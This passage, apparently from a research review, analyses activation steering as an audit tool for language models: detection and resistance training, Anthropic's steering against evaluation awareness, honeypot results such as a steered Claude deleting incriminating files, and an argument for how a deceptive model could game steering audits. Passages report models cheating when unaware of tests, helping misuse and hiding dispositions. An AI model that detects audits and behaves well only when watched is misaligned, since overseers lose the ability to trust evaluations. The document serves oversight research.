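After training, every model followed the steering more often, by 4 to 25 points. But strong steering often made the original models produce nonsense, which counted as a failure of the steering. The original Qwen 32B gave incoherent answers 55% of the time at strength 32, while the trained models remained fluent.

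Suppose, with invented numbers, that an original model gives 55 incoherent answers to 100 questions, 15 with the targeted error and 30 correct ones. After training, it gives 33 answers with the targeted error and 67 correct ones. The success rate of steering has more than doubled, but the targeted error makes up about a third of the coherent answers both before and after training. The actual results clearly show that detection training didn't make the models resistant to steering, but they are weaker evidence that it made them more susceptible. A success rate calculated only from coherent answers would help settle whether it did.

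The other test used Qwen 2.5 32B, 100 harmful requests and a vector that pushes the model to comply with them. Without steering, the original model complied with 1% of the requests and the trained one with 23%. At the highest steering strength, the figures were 19% and 55%. Most of that gap existed without steering, so fine-tuning itself had weakened the model's refusals. Steering multiplied the odds of compliance by about 23 in the original model and by about 4 in the trained one. The first number is very rough because the original model complied with only one request without steering, but there is no sign that the vector had a stronger effect after training.

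The models' general ability also declined, most of all in Gemma. The researchers could reduce this loss by scaling down the adapter, which moves the model partway back to the original.

| Scale of Gemma's adapter | MMLU | School mathematics | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 51.1% | 13.0% | 95% |
| 0.9 | 58.0% | 33.2% | 100% |
| 0.7 | 67.0% | 66.5% | 77% |
| 0.5 | 70.9% | 78.1% | 43% |
| 0 (original model) | 73.9% | 82.8% | 0% |

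At 0.9, which Fonseca Rivera and Africa call a favourable setting, Gemma lost 50 points on school mathematics, which would leave it of little use. At 0.7, it still detected most injections and kept much more of its ability. The LessWrong post *Avoiding steering awareness by optimizing steering* points out that a model fine-tuned this way is no longer the model that an auditor wants to assess.

### Why the models did not resist

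Fonseca Rivera and Africa give two explanations. One is that the models detect the injection and answer the question through different pathways. The signal in the detection direction leads to a report, but nothing uses it to cancel the vector's effect on the answer. The other is that fine-tuning overwrote some of what the models needed to recall facts and refuse harmful requests.

The lower test scores and the compliance without steering are direct evidence for the second explanation. That explanation also accounts for Gemma better than the paper's suggestion that detection training itself may raise susceptibility, because Gemma differs from the other models in how badly the fine-tuning damaged it. Qwen 32B detected more injections than Gemma but had a much smaller increase in susceptibility, which contradicts the paper's claim that the model with the strongest detection showed the largest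 increase.

The separate-pathways explanation is plausible but less well tested. The factual questions didn't ask about injections, so we don't know whether the detection signal appeared while the models answered them. If it didn't, the models failed to resist the steering because they hadn't detected it in that context, not because they couldn't use the signal. Measuring activations along the detection direction during the factual questions would distinguish these cases.

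The training didn't reward resistance to steering either. The models learned to report a vector, but no example showed them the right answer to an ordinary question under steering. In a post about the paper, Fonseca Rivera and Africa say they don't expect the gaps to persist in a sufficiently advanced model. They also say they had trouble keeping models fluent when they tried to train them to reject steering, because steering during training can change what the models learn.

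### Recovering in the middle of an answer

Some models resist steering a little without any such training. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain everyday and technical topics while steering them towards something unrelated. In one trial, Llama 3.3 70B began to explain probability in terms of body positions, wrote that it had made a mistake and started again with a better answer. It restarted and improved its answer in 3.8% of steered trials, while the four smaller models did so in less than 1%. None of the models restarted in the 7,892 trials without steering.

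The restarts seem to depend mostly on the text. When McKenzie and colleagues gave the off-topic beginnings of these answers to the same model without steering, it restarted in 7% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% under steering. Those restarts improved the answer about 95% of the time, compared with about half the time under steering. A model can therefore detect that its answer has gone wrong without detecting anything unusual in its activations.

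The improvement after a restart is harder to explain. When the researchers wrote an on-topic beginning for the model and then steered the rest, the continuation scored 30.4 for relevance, compared with 8.7 without that beginning. After the model's own correction, it scored 54.5. Recent on-topic text therefore accounts for about half of the improvement. The rest could come from the wording of the correction or from an internal change that counteracts the steering vector.

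McKenzie and colleagues also tried to teach this behaviour to Llama 3.1 8B by training it on artificial examples of answers that go off topic and then recover. The model restarted more often, but its restarts were no more successful. The training examples contained no steering, so the model learned to write corrections but had no practice making them while steered. Prompting was more effective for the 70-billion-parameter model, where an instruction to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off topic raised the rate of successful recoveries from 3.8% to 14.8%.

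### Training under active steering

Direct training seems to work better. JacoDuToit (2026) injected steering vectors into Qwen 2.5 7B during training and taught it to give the same answers as it did without steering, according to the Hugging Face model description *full_7b*. The table shows the results for vectors not used in training.

| Steering strength | Correct before training | Correct after | Targeted wrong answer before | Targeted wrong answer after |
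|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 88% | 98% | 12% | 2% |
| 0.8 | 40% | 85% | 49% | 15% |
| 1.0 | 4% | 74% | 81% | 23% |
| 1.2 | 0% | 60% | 79% | 34% |
| 1.6 | 0% | 20% | 66% | 62% |

The training used steering strengths up to 1.2, and the benefit mostly disappeared above that. At 1.6, the model gave more correct answers mainly because it gave fewer answers that were neither correct nor the targeted error. The test had only 17 questions, each combined with many vectors, so it doesn't show how well the resistance would carry over to other questions. The same kind of training worked less well in a smaller model, where it raised correct answers at strength 1.6 from 0% to only 4% (JacoDuToit, 2026, *full_3b*).

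A model can become harder to manipulate without detecting anything. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) found that training a model to begin its refusals in more varied ways can weaken attacks that remove a refusal direction. If a behaviour depends on several directions, removing one of them disrupts it less. JacoDuToit's model may likewise have learned to rely less on the layer where steering vectors were added, or to cancel common ones wherever they appear.

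JacoDuToit didn't train the models to report injections, and the published results don't include a detection rate. Asking the more resistant model, before and after the training, whether it notices injected thoughts would be an easy first test of whether learning to resist steering also improves detection. Fonseca Rivera and Africa leave open whether one model can learn to both resist and detect steering well, since the two tasks may compete for the same layers.

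## Steering in safety tests of frontier models

Anthropic has steered several Claude models in pre-release safety tests to make them less aware of being tested, because a model that recognizes a test may behave better in it than in ordinary use. Steering could defeat this purpose if the model noticed it. Developers steer models mostly in tests and experiments, so a model that detects steering has good evidence that it is in one.

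### Why developers steer against evaluation awareness

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs in an environment that tempts models to cheat. When the prompt began with a line saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour, it cheated in only 7%. The same line barely affected the model's predecessor, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The result is tentative, as peralice says, and covers a single environment. The line may also have reminded Fable 5.2 of the rules without changing its beliefs about being tested.

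Frontier models often recognize a safety test without being told, and developers want to know how they would behave if they didn't. Developers can make the test more realistic or steer the model away from recognizing it. Hua and colleagues (2025) took the second approach in *Steering evaluation-aware language models to act like they are deployed*, and Anthropic later used contrasting prompts from that paper. *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025) applied the idea to open models that reason in text before answering, and found that changing a model's awareness of a test can change how readily it complies with harmful requests. The paper favors steering over training on the reasoning text, because such training may teach a model to hide its intentions.

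### The test on Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the company's published report on that model, describes a steering test on 100 *honeypots*, scenarios that give a model a chance to misbehave when it seems to be unobserved. In one honeypot, Claude had been sharing a company's proprietary techniques with students. A compliance scan was about to reveal this, but Claude could first delete the files during a maintenance window when the system kept no log.

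Anthropic steered against 14 vectors, one at a time and at every token. Ten were features from a sparse autoencoder, such as one for fake or suspicious content. The other four were differences between contrasting prompts. For example, one prompt described the assistant as undergoing testing in a simulated conversation, and the other as having a conversation. Anthropic chose the steering strengths by trial and error and left out garbled transcripts. The table includes two further evaluations.

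| | Mentioned a test, unsteered | Misbehaved, unsteered | Misbehaved, steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 honeypots | over 80% | 0% | up to 8–9% |
| 50 research sabotage prompts | 100% | 0% | up to a few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

On the honeypots, every vector reduced how often Claude mentioned a test, but most produced misbehaviour in 5% of cases or fewer, and some produced none. The highest of the 14 results, 8 in 100, is compatible with a true rate of roughly 4% to 15%, and is somewhat inflated because it was selected as the highest. The older Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11% of the honeypots without any steering.

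In the scenario with the files, the unsteered model refused to delete them and didn't mention a test. When Anthropic steered against the vector for testing, the model did its routine work and then deleted the files. This suggests that awareness of a test can affect Claude's behaviour even when Claude doesn't mention it. But the steered model didn't reason about the deletion, which Anthropic says is unusual when a model misbehaves naturally. Steering may have made its reasoning worse, in which case the deletion is weak evidence of what Claude would do in ordinary use.

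Grant and colleagues warned that an intervention can work through a pathway that a model never uses on ordinary inputs. To check for this, Anthropic had an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 answer each honeypot ten times without steering. Among the answers that didn't mention a test, the natural activity of four of the features predicted misbehaviour slightly better than chance. The features therefore seem to play some role without steering, but they explain only a small part of the variation in misbehaviour.

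Anthropic concludes that Sonnet 4.5 behaves well partly because it recognizes tests. Anthropic adds that this needn't involve strategic deception, since recognizing a test might just remind the model of its ethical principles.

### Repeating the test on later models

Anthropic used a more uniform method for Claude Opus 4.6 and for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. It made vectors for every layer and scaled them so that a vector at strength 1 was as long as the average activation in the middle layer. It then steered at a strength of 0.1, roughly the highest strength at which strange outputs stayed rare. The table compares results from automated audits, in which another model acts out scenarios with Claude and a grader scores Claude's behaviour.

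| | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview (early version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vectors related to tests | 14 | 4 | 3 |
| Vectors with a clear effect on misbehaviour | several | 1 | 3 |
| Misbehaviour under steering, compared with unsteered models | no higher than Sonnet 4 or Opus 4.1 | higher than Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, lower than Sonnet 4.5 | lower than Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 |

In Opus 4.6, the vector that contrasts testing with conversation was again the effective one. It mainly made the model more willing to help users with harmful requests and to follow harmful instructions from its deployer. In separate tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime, misbehaviour stayed near zero under every vector, as did sycophancy and deception of users. Steering didn't improve answers to biology questions, so Anthropic found no sign that the model had been underperforming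 on purpose.

For Mythos Preview, Anthropic used steering vectors for recognizing a test, being monitored, and behaving differently when observed. Helping with misuse again increased the most. Average deception scores rose slightly, but no transcript scored above 4 out of 10.

These increases don't necessarily mean that ordinary tests make Claude look safer than it is. Anthropic points out that thinking about whether a request is a test may be part of how Claude recognizes attempts at misuse. If Claude does the same with real users, steering removes a safeguard that would have worked in practice.

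Steering also left much of the awareness in place. Anthropic applied an *activation oracle*, a language model that describes another model's activations in words, to Claude Opus 4.6 in the blackmail scenario. With steering, Claude almost stopped mentioning tests in its text, but the oracle still found signs of awareness in a fairly high share of transcripts. That share may be too high, because Anthropic sampled 50 tokens per transcript and counted the transcript if the oracle mentioned a test for any of them. If the oracle wrongly mentioned a test for 2% of tokens, 64% of transcripts would count even if Claude had no awareness of being tested. The fall in the share under steering is more informative than the share itself, since the same error would affect results with and without steering.

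### What random vectors rule out

A strong enough push in any direction might make a model behave badly. To check this, Anthropic steered Sonnet 4.5 with ten random autoencoder features. These features reduced mentions of a test less than the deliberately chosen vectors did, and never caused misbehaviour on the honeypots. The later tests used control vectors made from the differences between neutral sentences, such as one about a train arriving and one about a train leaving. These controls had smaller effects than the vectors that worked.

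This is good evidence that the meaning of the vectors matters, but the control for Sonnet 4.5 has two weaknesses. The random features had the same length as the chosen features, but Anthropic didn't standardize the length of the four vectors made from contrasting prompts, so some of those may have been longer than any control. There were also only ten controls. If a quarter of all features caused some misbehaviour, a random sample of ten would still contain none of them about 6% of the time.

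Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute repeated Anthropic's method on GLM-5, an open-weight model released in February 2026, in a blackmail scenario and found more troubling results. According to a summary by gentic.news, vectors from neutral contrasts systematically pushed behaviour in opposite directions. Stronger steering didn't always have a larger effect. One vector reduced mentions of a test and also reduced misbehaviour in the answers that didn't mention one. If awareness were holding the model back, one would expect misbehaviour in those answers to increase.

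Researchers need to test enough neutral vectors to estimate how widely their effects vary, and should compare the result of steering against awareness with that range, not just with the unsteered rate. Suppose a model blackmails someone in 20% of unsteered runs and in 28% of runs steered against awareness. The increase looks meaningful if the only controls are two neutral vectors that give 19% and 21%. But twenty neutral vectors might give rates from 12% to 30%, and 28% falls within that range.

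Random vectors are an even weaker control for detection. Claude Opus 4.1 reported random vectors much less often than concept vectors, and Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found a similar difference in Qwen. A model could therefore detect and react to a vector related to tests but not to a random one. Vectors made from differences between neutral sentences are probably a better control, because researchers make them the same way as the vectors they want to test. But they help only if the model detects both kinds about equally often, which researchers would have to measure.

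### Whether Claude noticed the steering

In its accounts of the three tests, Anthropic doesn't mention checking whether Claude noticed the steering. The activation oracle tested for awareness of being evaluated, but Claude could have recognized from the text alone that the contrived blackmail scenario was a test. So the remaining awareness isn't evidence that Claude detected the steering.

No audited model is known to have detected steering and used this to pass a test. But developers haven't reported looking for it, so the lack of known cases is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened.

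We can't infer from Claude Opus 4.1's 20% detection rate how often Claude would notice steering in these tests. In the safety tests, nobody told Claude to look for steering, which should make detection less likely. On the other hand, Lindsey steered only one layer at a time, whereas Anthropic made vectors for every layer of the later models. If it applied them all, their effects would accumulate in the residual stream, so even a strength of 0.1 per layer could produce a large change.

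The direction of the vector might also matter. A model that detects something odd still has to conclude that it is in a test, and vectors that suppress test awareness push against that conclusion. They might therefore be less likely to alert a model than an honesty vector of the same size, although nobody seems to have compared the two.

Anthropic could check this fairly easily by asking Lindsey's question while steering with the vectors from its safety tests, at the same layers and strengths. It could repeat the question with the neutral vectors and with no steering. Recording the logits would also help, since models can register steering without reporting it.

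### Evaluation awareness in the newest models

Evaluation awareness has become a more pressing problem since these tests. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations could largely distinguish tests from real use, but that the company had seen only modest effects on behaviour. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable, and that readers should consider this absence alongside the findings on evaluation awareness.

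Anthropic scored transcripts of its automated audits of Claude Mythos 5.2 for signs that the model internally treated the situation as a test and let this shape an important choice. According to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, 43% of transcripts scored 6 or more out of 10, up from 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. In the same post, cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how, or how much, the awareness changed the model's behaviour. A steering test like the earlier ones could have provided an imperfect estimate.

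The scores come from reading the model's internal states, so, like probes, they can't show that awareness caused a choice.

Counting how often a model mentions a test is also becoming less useful. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes Mythos 5.1 as among the most capable models the company has tested at controlling the content of its own reasoning. Such a model could recognize a test, or steering, without mentioning it in the text that developers read.

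### Finding planted behaviours with an honesty vector

An auditor who steers Claude doesn't know in advance what there is to find. AuditBench uses models with deliberately planted hidden behaviours, so researchers can check an auditor's conclusions against a known answer.

The honesty vector that came with AuditBench did badly on a group of models that their builders had trained especially hard not to confess. An automated investigator found the hidden behaviour in 35% to 39% of cases with this vector, compared with 42% to 44% without any steering. In 2026, another group of researchers gave the investigator a better vector, and the rate rose to 83% to 91%.

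The researchers made the new vector from 50 scenarios, which Llama 3.3 70B answered under two system prompts, one honest and one malicious. They averaged the activations over each answer and trained a probe to separate the two sets. They used the probe's weights as the steering vector and found that layer 26 of 80 worked best.

The probe also provided a threshold that separates honest from dishonest activations. Ordinary steering adds the same vector to every token, but the new methods change only tokens that score below the threshold. One method moves those tokens to a fixed score on the honest side. The other mirrors them across the threshold, so tokens further from it move further. If the threshold is 0 and the fixed score is 3, the first method moves a token at −2 and a token at −0.1 to 3. A simple mirror moves them to 2 and 0.1, so the second token hardly changes.

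This difference matters for ordinary tasks, because many harmless tokens also score near or below the threshold. On everyday requests, a judge preferred the mirrored model's answers to the unsteered model's 42% of the time, where 50% would mean no loss of quality. The judge preferred answers from the method with the fixed score only 9% of the time, about the same as for ordinary steering.

The fixed score might also be easier to detect. The method gives every token it changes the same score along the honesty direction, whereas natural scores vary. The mirror preserves more of this variation and makes smaller changes near the threshold. The researchers measured honesty, fluency and general ability, but did not report whether the models detected either method.

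The AuditBench result shows several things that a test on Claude can't. It shows how often this kind of audit exposes a disposition that really exists, and that the choice of vector can determine whether the tool is useful or worse than using no tool. It also shows that a vector from a trusted model can work on a later version that hides something, because the researchers made the vector from the original Llama before anyone planted a behaviour. This helps an auditor who can't get honest answers from the suspect model.

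Every audited model had a planted behaviour, so the discovery rate doesn't show how often the investigator would wrongly report one. Measuring that requires running the same audit on models without planted behaviours. The behaviours also came from deliberate fine-tuning, and dispositions that arise in ordinary training may respond differently to the vector.

The result is even weaker evidence about detection. AuditBench's builders trained the models not to confess, but didn't train them to notice steering or to behave differently under it. The high discovery rate shows that most of these models failed to hide their behaviour from the investigator, whether or not they detected the steering vector. To test whether an audit still works when models can detect steering, the builders would have to add models that hide their behaviour specifically when steered.

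### Searching for steering that models seldom report

When several settings steer a model equally well, it makes sense for an auditor to pick one the model is less likely to detect. A prototype tool from 2026 searches for such settings automatically. For a given model and concept, it tries many combinations of layer and strength, up to the point where the model stops answering properly.

At each setting, the tool measures three things:

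- *Effectiveness*: another language model compares steered and unsteered answers to open-ended prompts, such as a request for a short story, and rates how much of the concept the steering added. A rating of 5 out of 10 counts as 50%.
- *Quality*: the answers have to be coherent, and the model has to get at least three quarters of a few simple questions right.
- *Detection*: the tool explains Lindsey's experiment to the model, writes the start of an answer that claims to detect a thought, and lets the model name the concept. It does this 30 times and counts the correct names.

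The tool's developer tested it on Gemma 3 27B with the concepts garlic, silk and wrists. For garlic, nearly every setting with an effectiveness above 30% had a detection rate above 90%. For silk, steering at layer 29 with 85% of the maximum usable strength had an effectiveness of 48.2%, and the model never named the concept. The stories at this setting were coherent, and silk was a visible theme. A few settings for wrists looked promising, but there were too few trials to be sure.

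The contrast between garlic and silk arises partly because the developer chose the three concepts for their different detection rates in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*. The search therefore shows that good settings exist for at least one concept, but not how common they are. On Qwen3 32B, the search found no useful settings. The model named the right concept in only one of 14,040 trials, but steering effectiveness never exceeded 5.6%.

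The error bars are also wide. A model that names the concept 10% of the time would still give no correct answers in 30 trials about 4% of the time. This matters more when searching many settings for the best one, because some will look undetected by luck. The developer plans to retest promising settings on new prompts.

A more basic problem is that the tool measures whether the model can identify the steered concept, not whether it detects steering. The tool itself writes the part of the answer that says whether the model has been steered, so the model only has to name a concept. A model that noticed the steering every time but always guessed "apple", the most common wrong guess in Lederman and Mahowald's experiments, would get a detection rate of 0%.

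The tool also queries the model without writing the start of its answer. This comes closer to measuring detection but still relies on the model's own reports. If the model is deceptive, searching for settings that produce few reports could select those where it detects the steering but doesn't report it. The developer plans to replace the reports with measurements of the model's internal states, although it tried this once and found the measurements too hard to calibrate.

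An auditor could run the same search on an honesty vector, using AuditBench models to measure effectiveness. The search would score settings by discovery rate instead of the rating for short stories, so settings that expose hidden behaviour would rank above those that only change the subject.

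## Whether the attack on LIME and SHAP carries over to steering audits

The classifiers that fooled LIME and SHAP passed an audit by answering altered inputs harmlessly and real ones with bias. A deceptive language model could in principle pass a steering audit in a similar way, by behaving well whenever it notices that someone has altered its activations. The two cases correspond closely:

| Attack on LIME and SHAP | Steering audit |
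|---|---|
| Altered copies of a real case | Steered activations |
| Detector that separates altered copies from real cases | Steering awareness, or a vaguer sense that something is odd |
| Biased classifier f, which decides real cases | Hidden disposition, which shows in ordinary use |
| Harmless classifier ψ, which answers altered copies | Good behaviour under steering |
| Regulator who reads explanations | Auditor who reads transcripts |

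The main difference is that people built the switch between f and ψ, whereas a language model would have to acquire one in training.

### The argument and who has made it

Applied to language models, the argument has five premises:

1. Steering puts a model into states that differ from those in ordinary use.
2. The model can register the difference while it works on an unrelated question.
3. It can make its behaviour depend on what it has registered, although the steering vector is still acting on it.
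4. Something gives a deceptive model this dependence, even though nobody builds it in on purpose.
5. The resulting behaviour looks like that of a harmless model.

A model that meets all five conditions can pass the audit and keep its disposition. The attack on LIME and SHAP shows that the corresponding conditions can all hold in one system, but it does not show that they are likely to hold in a language model.

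Fonseca Rivera and Africa come closest to making this argument. They warn that a model could change its responses depending on whether someone is manipulating it, and that steering-based evaluations may have only a "limited window of reliability". They don't mention the attack on LIME and SHAP, and no published work appears to make the full comparison.

An earlier forum post, *Training models to detect activation steering*, compares the problem to the Hawthorne effect, named after a factory where workers became more productive because researchers were observing them. The post describes a small DeepSeek model trained to report 95% of injections, but leaves open whether any model yet behaves differently because of steering. *Avoiding steering awareness by optimizing steering* raises the same concern and also doesn't claim that the problem has affected any real evaluation.

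The workers in the Hawthorne studies weren't trying to deceive anyone, so that comparison requires fewer assumptions than the one with LIME. A model could also behave better under steering without intending to mislead, and the auditor would still draw the wrong conclusion.

Auditors could also suppress the model's representation of tampering, but that would be another intervention, with its own trace and side effects. There may also be no single representation to suppress, since the evidence of steering in Gemma was spread over hundreds of thousands of components.

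### Noticing without being asked

The first premise, that steered activations differ from natural ones, has the best support. Mishra and colleagues proved that almost no steered state matches one that a prompt produces, and Grant and colleagues measured the difference in real models. It is less clear whether models detect this difference.

*Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can detect changes to their activations that carry no meaning. The researchers gave two sentences to each of four models with 8 to 32 billion parameters and disturbed the activations of one sentence at every layer. They either added random noise or used dropout, which sets a random share of the numbers to zero and scales up the rest. When the disturbance was strong enough, all four models identified the disturbed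 sentence about 80% of the time or more, and two Qwen models reached 100%. At very low strengths, none did better than guessing. The researchers hadn't fine-tuned any of the models for the task.

As a control, Fornasiere and colleagues asked easy questions about the content, such as which sentence was about animals. Qwen3 32B could locate noise with a standard deviation between 0.09 and 0.24 and still answer over 95% of the easy questions correctly. For Llama 3.1 8B, this range was only 0.01 to 0.011. They conclude that, within these ranges, the models weren't simply choosing the disturbed sentence whatever the question.

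A weaker pull towards the disturbed sentence could still explain the result. As an invented example, noise might add 2 to the logit of that sentence's letter. The model would still answer the question about animals correctly if the right letter's logit started 8 higher, but it would always pick the disturbed sentence on the question about the disturbance if the two logits started equal. A question with no clear answer, such as which sentence is more interesting, would be a better control.

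The task is also much easier than noticing steering in an audit. The prompt told the models to look for a disturbance and included an undisturbed sentence next to the disturbed one. An auditor who steers at every token gives the model nothing unsteered to compare against and doesn't ask it to compare. These differences may also explain why these models located random noise so well, while Claude rarely reported random vectors.

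### Acting while the vector is still there

In the attack on LIME, the detector receives an altered input but is itself unaltered. A steered model has to use the altered activations to detect the change and respond to it. If an auditor steers at one layer, earlier layers work normally but receive no trace of the vector except through words the steered model has already written. Later layers receive a trace directly, but the vector also influences their processing.

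The evidence so far suggests that this is a serious obstacle. The models that Fonseca Rivera and Africa trained to detect steering did not resist it. In the experiments by McKenzie and colleagues, Llama 3.3 70B was much worse at correcting its answers while steering continued. It corrected itself mostly within a narrow range of steering strengths, because weak steering gave it little to correct and strong steering made it repeat itself.

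The same researchers found 26 autoencoder features that contribute to these corrections. When they set these features to zero, the share of answers with a restart fell from 7.4% to 5.5%. Setting random features to zero caused no reduction. Internal processes therefore seem to contribute to the corrections, along with the strange text. But the researchers steered towards unrelated topics, which leaves open what happens with vectors for honesty or harmful content.

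Training can partly overcome this obstacle. JacoDuToit made a Qwen model considerably more resistant to steering by training it while steering was active. A deceptive model also wouldn't have to cancel the whole steering vector. It could become more honest about most things and still hide the one fact that matters.

Recognizing a situation can also change a model's behaviour without the model mentioning that situation. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* used a model fine-tuned to behave differently in tests and separated a direction for recognizing tests from one for choosing how to act. Steering along the recognition direction made the model act more as it does in tests, without a proportional increase in how often it mentioned tests. Because the steering added the recognition directly, the experiment doesn't show that an unrelated vector would trigger it.

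### How a model could acquire the link

The company in the LIME attack has a reason to deceive, knows which tool to expect, and can produce as many labelled examples as it likes. A language model has none of these by default. If developers steer only in audits and never train on the results, training doesn't reward the model for reacting to steering.

The link could arise in at least three ways, one of which is training that itself alters activations. Fornasiere and colleagues point out that a model that can tell training from ordinary use has an incentive to give the expected answer in training, where a wrong answer would change its weights, and its own preferred answer elsewhere. Some developers use dropout in training, and Qwen3 32B could distinguish dropout from noise with an average accuracy above 70% after nine pairs of labelled examples in the prompt. But the researchers consider this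 signal fairly easy to remove, and the tested models had not been trained with dropout or noise, according to their documentation.

Training a model to resist tampering could also weaken steering audits by accident, even if the model has no reason to deceive anyone. McKenzie and colleagues note that a model can't distinguish helpful steering from hostile steering, so resistance to attackers could interfere with safety measures too.

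The third, perhaps the most plausible, starts from evaluation awareness. Some models already behave better when they recognize a test, so they would only have to treat steering as a sign of a test. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed*, Hua and colleagues made a model behave differently in tests than in ordinary use, partly by training it on documents that described those behaviours. Training on text can therefore help connect a situation with a behaviour. Nobody seems to have tested whether published descriptions of steering audits have a similar effect.

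Models also seem capable of the reasoning this would take. According to the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, models in reinforcement learning now sometimes reason about the training process and what the grader wants. That isn't evidence that they reason about steering, and a vector that suppresses evaluation awareness would make it harder for a model to infer from the steering that it is being tested.

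Noticing a test doesn't always improve a model's behaviour either. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that models that recognize a safety test may refuse harmful requests, but may also comply because they take the task to be hypothetical. A model's reaction to steering could make the model look worse, unlike ψ, which the company in the LIME attack chose because it looks harmless.

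### One transcript against an average

LIME's explanation summarizes many altered copies, so the company can still hide its model's use of race if its detector misses a few of them. If the detector catches 95% of the copies, LIME gives the decoy a weight of about 0.95 and race about 0.05 in a balanced example. A regulator would probably see nothing wrong. But an auditor who reads transcripts doesn't have to average them, because a single clear confession can expose a model.

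If a model notices each intervention with probability d, independently of the others, the chance that it notices all n is dⁿ. At a detection rate of 95%, close to the best fine-tuned model's, the chance of noticing all of 100 interventions is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. At 20%, like Claude Opus 4.1's rate when the prompt explained the experiment, the chance of noticing all of ten is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million.

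A missed intervention exposes the model only if the vector brings out the disposition. If it does so with probability q whenever the model fails to notice, and the model always behaves well when it does notice, the chance that the audit exposes nothing is

(1 − (1 − d) · q)ⁿ

| Detection rate d | Exposure when unnoticed q | Interventions n | Chance of a clean audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 100% | 100 | 0.6% |
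| 95% | 80% | 100 | 1.7% |
| 95% | 10% | 100 | 61% |
| 20% | 100% | 10 | 0.00001% |
| 20% | 80% | 10 | 0.004% |
| 20% | 10% | 10 | 43% |

When the steering vector is weak, a model is likely to pass the audit even if it rarely detects steering. In the last row, a model that never detected steering would still pass 35% of the time, so detection accounts for only a small part of the 43% pass rate.

The independence assumption matters even more. Gemma reported some concepts far more often than others, so noticing seems to depend heavily on the vector. Suppose a model with an average detection rate of 20% always notices a fifth of all vectors and never notices the rest. An auditor who asks ten questions with one vector faces a 20% chance that the model notices every time, instead of the one in ten million that independence would imply. Asking a hundred more questions with the same vector wouldn't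 reduce that chance, but testing nine more vectors would, provided noticing one doesn't mean the model will notice the others too.

Misses can also be correlated within a conversation. A model that detects steering once may behave carefully for the rest of the conversation, so ten questions in one conversation give less protection than ten separate conversations.

False alarms matter much less to a deceptive model. In Fonseca Rivera and Africa's statistical model, a detector can catch more interventions by accepting more false alarms. The table shows this for an ideal detector with a signal-to-noise ratio of 2 and ten independent interventions.

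| False-positive rate | Detection rate | Chance of noticing all ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | about 1 in 20,000 |
| 20% | 88% | 27% |
| 50% | 98% | 79% |

A model that waits for a rare chance to cause harm could mistake half of its ordinary conversations for audits, behave well in them, and lose little. The company in the LIME attack loses more from false alarms, because it wants to discriminate in every decision. Experiments that report detection at a false-positive rate near zero may therefore underestimate how well a deceptive model could protect itself. But a real model may not be able to adjust its detection threshold freely.

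### Clean and incriminating results

Gaming an audit makes a deceptive model look harmless, so it mainly makes clean results less trustworthy. Incriminating results may be misleading for a different reason, since steering may have caused the bad behaviour by pushing the model off-distribution. The table uses the earlier example of an auditor who thinks there is a 20% chance of a hidden disposition, and adds the possibility that steering makes some harmless models misbehave. All the numbers are invented.

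| Deceptive models exposed | Harmless models that misbehave | Chance of a disposition after a clean result | After an incriminating result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0% | 5% | 100% |
| 10% | 0% | 18% | 100% |
| 80% | 5% | 5% | 80% |
| 10% | 5% | 19% | 33% |

If harmless models never misbehave under steering, an incriminating result is conclusive however well deceptive models hide. But if some harmless models do misbehave, deceptive models that game the audit weaken incriminating results too, because fewer deceptive models misbehave and a larger share of the bad transcripts comes from harmless ones. Harmless models could also add to the bad transcripts by noticing the steering, deciding the situation isn't real and complying with a harmful request.

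The talk on evaluation awareness raises a similar doubt about clean results in ordinary tests. If a model mentions being tested in 20% of runs, it isn't clear how far to trust the other 80%. The same doubt applies to steered runs in which the model reports nothing unusual.

Some incriminating results are also stronger evidence than others. An off-distribution state can easily produce a harmful sentence, but it is unlikely to produce correct answers to hard questions. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (Tice, Kreer and colleagues, 2024) relies on this when it adds noise to a model's weights to look for deliberate underperformance. Noise normally makes a model worse, so an improvement suggests the model had been holding back. If performance doesn't improve, the model may have no hidden ability, or the noise may have failed to bring it out.

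A secret that the auditor can verify is also strong evidence. *Fuzzing LLMs sometimes makes them reveal their secrets*, a forum post about adding noise to weights or activations, argues that a method that only sometimes produces correct answers can still be very useful if someone can tell which answers are correct. A comment on the post suggests that noise works because deceiving is more complex than telling the truth, so the method might work less well on more capable models.

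### Which checks address which worry

Some checks help with clean results and others with incriminating ones, so an auditor needs both.

| Check | Clean results | Incriminating results |
|---|---|---|
| Audit models with planted dispositions | Estimates how often the audit exposes them | Shows how many bad transcripts to expect from deceptive models |
| Audit models without planted dispositions | Little help | Estimates how often steering alone causes bad behaviour |
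| Measure detection with the audit's own vectors and strengths | Shows whether gaming is possible, but not whether it happens | Little help |
| Use several vectors and kinds of intervention | Makes it harder for a model to notice all of them | Shows whether the result depends on one vector |
| Verify a confession without steering | Little help | Can rule out an artefact |

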